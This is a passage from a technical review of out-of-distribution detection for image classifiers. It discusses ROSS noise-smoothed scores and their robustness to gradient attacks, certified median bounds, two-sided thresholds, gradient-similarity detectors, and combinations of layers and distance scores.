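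The local mean and variance would have to beat scores that need a single forward pass. The closest available evidence comes from Stoica and colleagues, who used the same networks and datasets. Their spread score is well below the softmax baseline in all four columns, but it comes from the slope of an entropy score, so a full Jacobian norm for the logits might do better or worse.

### Attacks and smoothed detectors

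An attacker who knows a detector can optimise an OOD input until the detector accepts it. ROSS is meant to make this harder. Its main defence is the median, which a few extreme scores can't move far. The noise spread then acts as a bonus, but only for images that already look familiar. In the ROSS convention, a higher score means "more ID":

score = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/s)

Here m is the median, s is the median absolute deviation, t is the value that 95% of ID validation images exceed, and λ is a constant, usually 0.05. Suppose t = 0.80. An image with m = 0.90 and s = 0.01 gets a score of 1.40, while one with the same median and s = 0.05 gets 1.00. An image with m = 0.60 gets 0.60 however stable it is. The gate exists because some far-OOD images have stable scores.

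Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS against projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that changes the score most, up to a fixed limit per pixel. The table shows how noise strength affected the AUROC on CIFAR-10 when the attack tried to raise the scores of OOD images. All values are percentages.

| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
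|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

Without smoothing, the same base score fell to 24.1% and 3.5% under the two attacks. ROSS improves on this greatly, but under the stronger attack it only raises the detector to about chance. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS stayed below 45% at that limit. More noise makes the detector harder to attack but worse on ordinary images.

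The paper claims empirical resistance to attacks that raise or lower the score, not a proven bound. A provable bound exists for medians under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If an attack moves the image by a distance r, the new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. But changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 moves it by 0.87, almost nine times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the quantiles too extreme for the bound to be useful.

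Most of these attacks targeted the base score rather than ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly by averaging gradients over the noise, but this attack was weaker and left the AUROC about three points higher. No comparable tests are known for the local mean or variance of a Jacobian norm.

### Two-sided rules, more layers and distances

Supporters of sensitivity scores can answer some of these objections. A two-sided threshold handles OOD inputs that are sometimes too sensitive and sometimes too stable, but it detects fewer of them than a one-sided threshold on the correct side. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that OOD scores have the same spread around a mean of 2. If both thresholds accept 95% of ID inputs, a one-sided threshold that flags high scores detects 64% of OOD inputs, while a two-sided one detects 52%.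 If the OOD mean is −2 instead, the same one-sided threshold detects almost none of them, and the two-sided threshold still detects 52%.

No known study tests a two-sided rule on the local mean or variance. The ROSS results suggest that getting the direction right wouldn't be enough. On CIFAR-100, reversing the spread score would give an average AUROC of 65.7%, below the 69.9% that the median score reaches alone. On ImageNet, the reversed score would average 61.6%, compared with 84.2% for the median score.

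A more general version of the two-sided rule looks for unusual combinations of several quantities. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (2021), Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues compute the input gradient of the loss once for each possible class, keep only the signs, and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. They summarise the similarities in ten statistics and train an outlier detector on clean images only. The gradients for the classes that the network didn't predict tend to point the same way on clean images and agree less on OOD images. Schwinn and colleagues report that the gradient for the predicted class alone isn't sufficient, and that the full method is highly competitive on common OOD tasks.

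Confidence explains part of this pattern. If vⱼ is row j of the logit Jacobian, the loss gradient for class i is Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − vᵢ. When the network is certain of class k, the gradient becomes vₖ − vᵢ, so the gradients for all the other classes share the term vₖ. If there are ten perpendicular rows of equal length, any two of these gradients have a similarity of 0.5, compared with −0.11 when all classes are equally likely. Schwinn and colleagues show that the average similarity also distinguishes some kinds of MNIST input that the softmax score doesn't, which confidence alone wouldn't explain. Their method uses the directions of the Jacobian's rows, which a Frobenius norm discards.

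Combining several layers has produced mixed results. Averaging over all layers improved BLOOD's performance on some datasets and worsened it on others. In the OpenOOD results, a Mahalanobis score that combines several layers had an AUROC of 60.43% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, compared with 84.20% for the ordinary version. Early layers may mainly add information about colour and texture.

Combining sensitivity with distance has a better theoretical basis. Far along a ray, the local variance is zero, but the features usually keep growing, so their distance from the training features grows too. The combination can't help with directions that the first layer maps to zero, unless the distance uses the raw pixels. For near-OOD images, the benefit depends on whether the two scores fail on different images.

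Stoica and colleagues tested one such combination by applying ROSS to fDBD, a score that approximates an image's distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Under the attack with a limit of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 43.5% for fDBD to 74.6%. Much of this gain may come from the median, because without an attack the median of the fDBD scores reached 86.8%, slightly above the full combination's 86.6%. With the entropy score, adding the spread raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 83.7% to 84.7% and cut FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%, but it changed the AUROC by less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. No known published test combines the local mean or variance of a Jacobian norm with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.
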